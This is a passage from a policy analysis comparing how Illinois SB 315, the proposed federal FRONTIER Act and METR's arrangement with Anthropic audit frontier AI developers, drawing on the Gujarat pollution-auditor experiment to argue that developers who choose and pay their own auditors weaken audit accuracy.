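SB 315 entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted copies of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company can ban note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The Act does not expressly grant access to staff or computer systems, so a company might refuse to let an auditor question an engineer or search the chip logs.

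Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask to see the report itself, the Act still lets the company redact it.

Only the Attorney General can sue. A company that skips its first audit risks a fine of up to $1 million, rising to as much as $3 million for later violations. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, an audit that examines compute records might cost at least as much as the first fine.

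SB 315 covers internal use by requiring the company to write a framework that explains how it manages the resulting risks. The auditor reports whether the company kept the promises in its framework and describes the company's internal controls, but doesn't have to judge whether the promises were adequate.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also require someone to judge that. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) and the bill itself. Its sponsors include two Democrats, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee.

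The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, but with access to staff and systems. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization". This verifier would assess whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards were good enough, including for models it uses internally.

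Each verifier would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to approve its methods and find it independent of the AI industry. The developer would choose a licensed verifier and presumably pay it. The bill doesn't limit switching between verifiers, although the Under Secretary's rules might. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

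The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time so that the company could not edit it before officials saw it. Each report would have to describe any material limits on the verifier's access. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

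Developers could face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. If a company gained $200 million by refusing to show a verifier the records of a training run, the maximum fine would equal that gain after 200 days. The penalty under SB 315 would be too small to matter much to the company.

The verifier's standard is less convincing. Safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expected $5 billion of benefits and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm would be $1 billion, so the model would pass. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected harm would be $10 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions, and a developer could hire the more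 optimistic one.

The table compares the bill's verifiers with the other arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act verifiers (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic | The company | The company | The company, among licensed verifiers |
| Who pays | METR's own funders | Presumably the company | The company | Presumably the company |
| Who licenses | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Commerce Department |
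| Who can dismiss | Presumably Anthropic | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Presumably the company; Commerce can revoke the licence |
| Access | Most internal systems, by agreement | Not specified | Necessary materials | Necessary records, staff and systems |
| Internal use | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Entry to data centres | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
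| Who can act on a bad finding | Anthropic | The company's board | Attorney General, if the company broke the Act | Secretary of Commerce; federal and some state attorneys general |

### The Gujarat experiment

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Their 2013 paper, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator.

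The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories. They picked 233 at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- the regulator's scheme assigned auditors to factories at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- a separate team went back and remeasured a random sample of about a fifth of their readings;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

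Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The difference persisted when the researchers compared audits by the same firm under both systems, so it wasn't only because the new system used more honest firms.

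The factories under the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The experiment cannot show which of the changes had the largest effect, because the factories got them all together.

### Would the same changes work for AI?

None of the AI arrangements assigns auditors at random or pays them from a central fund. METR's arrangement comes closest to central funding, because METR does not depend on Anthropic's fees. The FRONTIER Act has the closest provision for rechecking, under which the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. But these assessments would be optional, and the original verifier could carry them out.

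A verifier of frontier developers would also have very few clients. Suppose it has five, which pay it equally, and a harsh report carries a 10% chance of losing the client concerned. On average, honesty costs the verifier

0.1 × 20% = 2%

of its income. A careless approval would cost it its licence, and all its income, if the model later proved unsafe. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, carelessness costs only 0.1%.

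Now suppose the government rechecks a fifth of approvals at random, detects half of the careless ones and revokes the licence each time. The expected cost of carelessness rises by

0.2 × 0.5 × 100% = 10%,

and honesty becomes the cheaper choice. These figures are invented, but the disasters that the bill is meant to prevent are so rare that the threat of one will not discipline verifiers by itself. The bill also makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over such a disaster, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

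A government could adopt the Gujarat system of payment fairly easily. Illinois already plans to charge large developers the cost of administering its law, and the FRONTIER Act would collect fees for its register of developers. Legislators could fund the auditors through similar fees and let the agency assign them. A developer would need a right to object to an auditor with a conflict of interest or poor security, but it shouldn't be able to object because the last report was critical.

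AI audits would be harder to recheck than Gujarat's pollution audits. A second team can measure the soot from a chimney again, and it could repeat a test of an AI model if the company had kept the same version, but it could not remeasure a verifier's opinion that a model's benefits outweigh its risks. The number of chips in a building and the compute used in a training run are much more like soot measurements, so the lesson from Gujarat applies best to these figures, which neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act expressly requires auditors to verify.

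### Private skill and public authority

Supporters of private verifiers argue that governments are too slow and lack the skills for this work. Fathom, an organisation that advocates independent verification, wants competing verifiers because AI changes faster than any law. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says specialists from the industry have more expertise and capacity than governments. The investor David Sacks has mocked Amodei for wanting "a DMV for AI", according to the headline of Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The DMV is the American driver-licensing office, known for its long queues.

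The argument about skill has merit. Private bodies can pay more and hire faster than an office like New York's. METR also seems to have obtained more from OpenAI by invitation than California's Attorney General did by subpoena.

The argument that competition makes auditors more accurate is much weaker if the company being audited is the customer. Gujarat's auditors also competed, but their customers wanted to pass. Competition would improve accuracy only if whoever assigned the work rewarded accuracy. A government could do this by giving more audits to verifiers whose findings were confirmed when rechecked.

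A public inspector's main advantage is that the company cannot send them away. Public officials can also compel witnesses to answer, and they are accountable to legislators and courts. METR can publish an alarming finding about Anthropic but cannot make the company stop using a model, whereas the Secretary of Commerce could under the FRONTIER Act.

Public agencies do not always use their power to act, as Silicon Valley Bank and Davis-Besse showed. They are not always better at finding problems either. Auditors exposed slightly more of the corporate frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied than the SEC did. It makes sense for private specialists to do the testing and for a public agency to choose and pay them, recheck their work and act on it. The FRONTIER Act provides for the licence and the power to act, but it lets developers choose who tests them, which is the part of the old system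 that failed in Gujarat.

### Auditors and a company's own chips

The company that has given evaluators the most access to its offices rents most of its chips, so its cloud suppliers can already confirm some of what METR learns. Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of theirs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a month-long pilot early in 2026 in which four developers, including Google and Meta but not SpaceX, gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Such access is a good way to study disclosed models, but evaluators depend on the company to tell them which models exist.

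An Illinois auditor could justify asking for chip logs only if the logs were relevant to a promise in the company's framework. A FRONTIER Act verifier could argue that the logs were reasonably necessary for judging the company's controls, and the Under Secretary could settle the question by issuing a rule. Without detailed logs, an audit would stay at the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues consider too low to detect an undisclosed training run.

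METR's team is more likely to hear about such a run because it works among people who might mention it. METR could publish what it had heard if Anthropic's redactions did not cover the run, but it could not enter the data centre to check.
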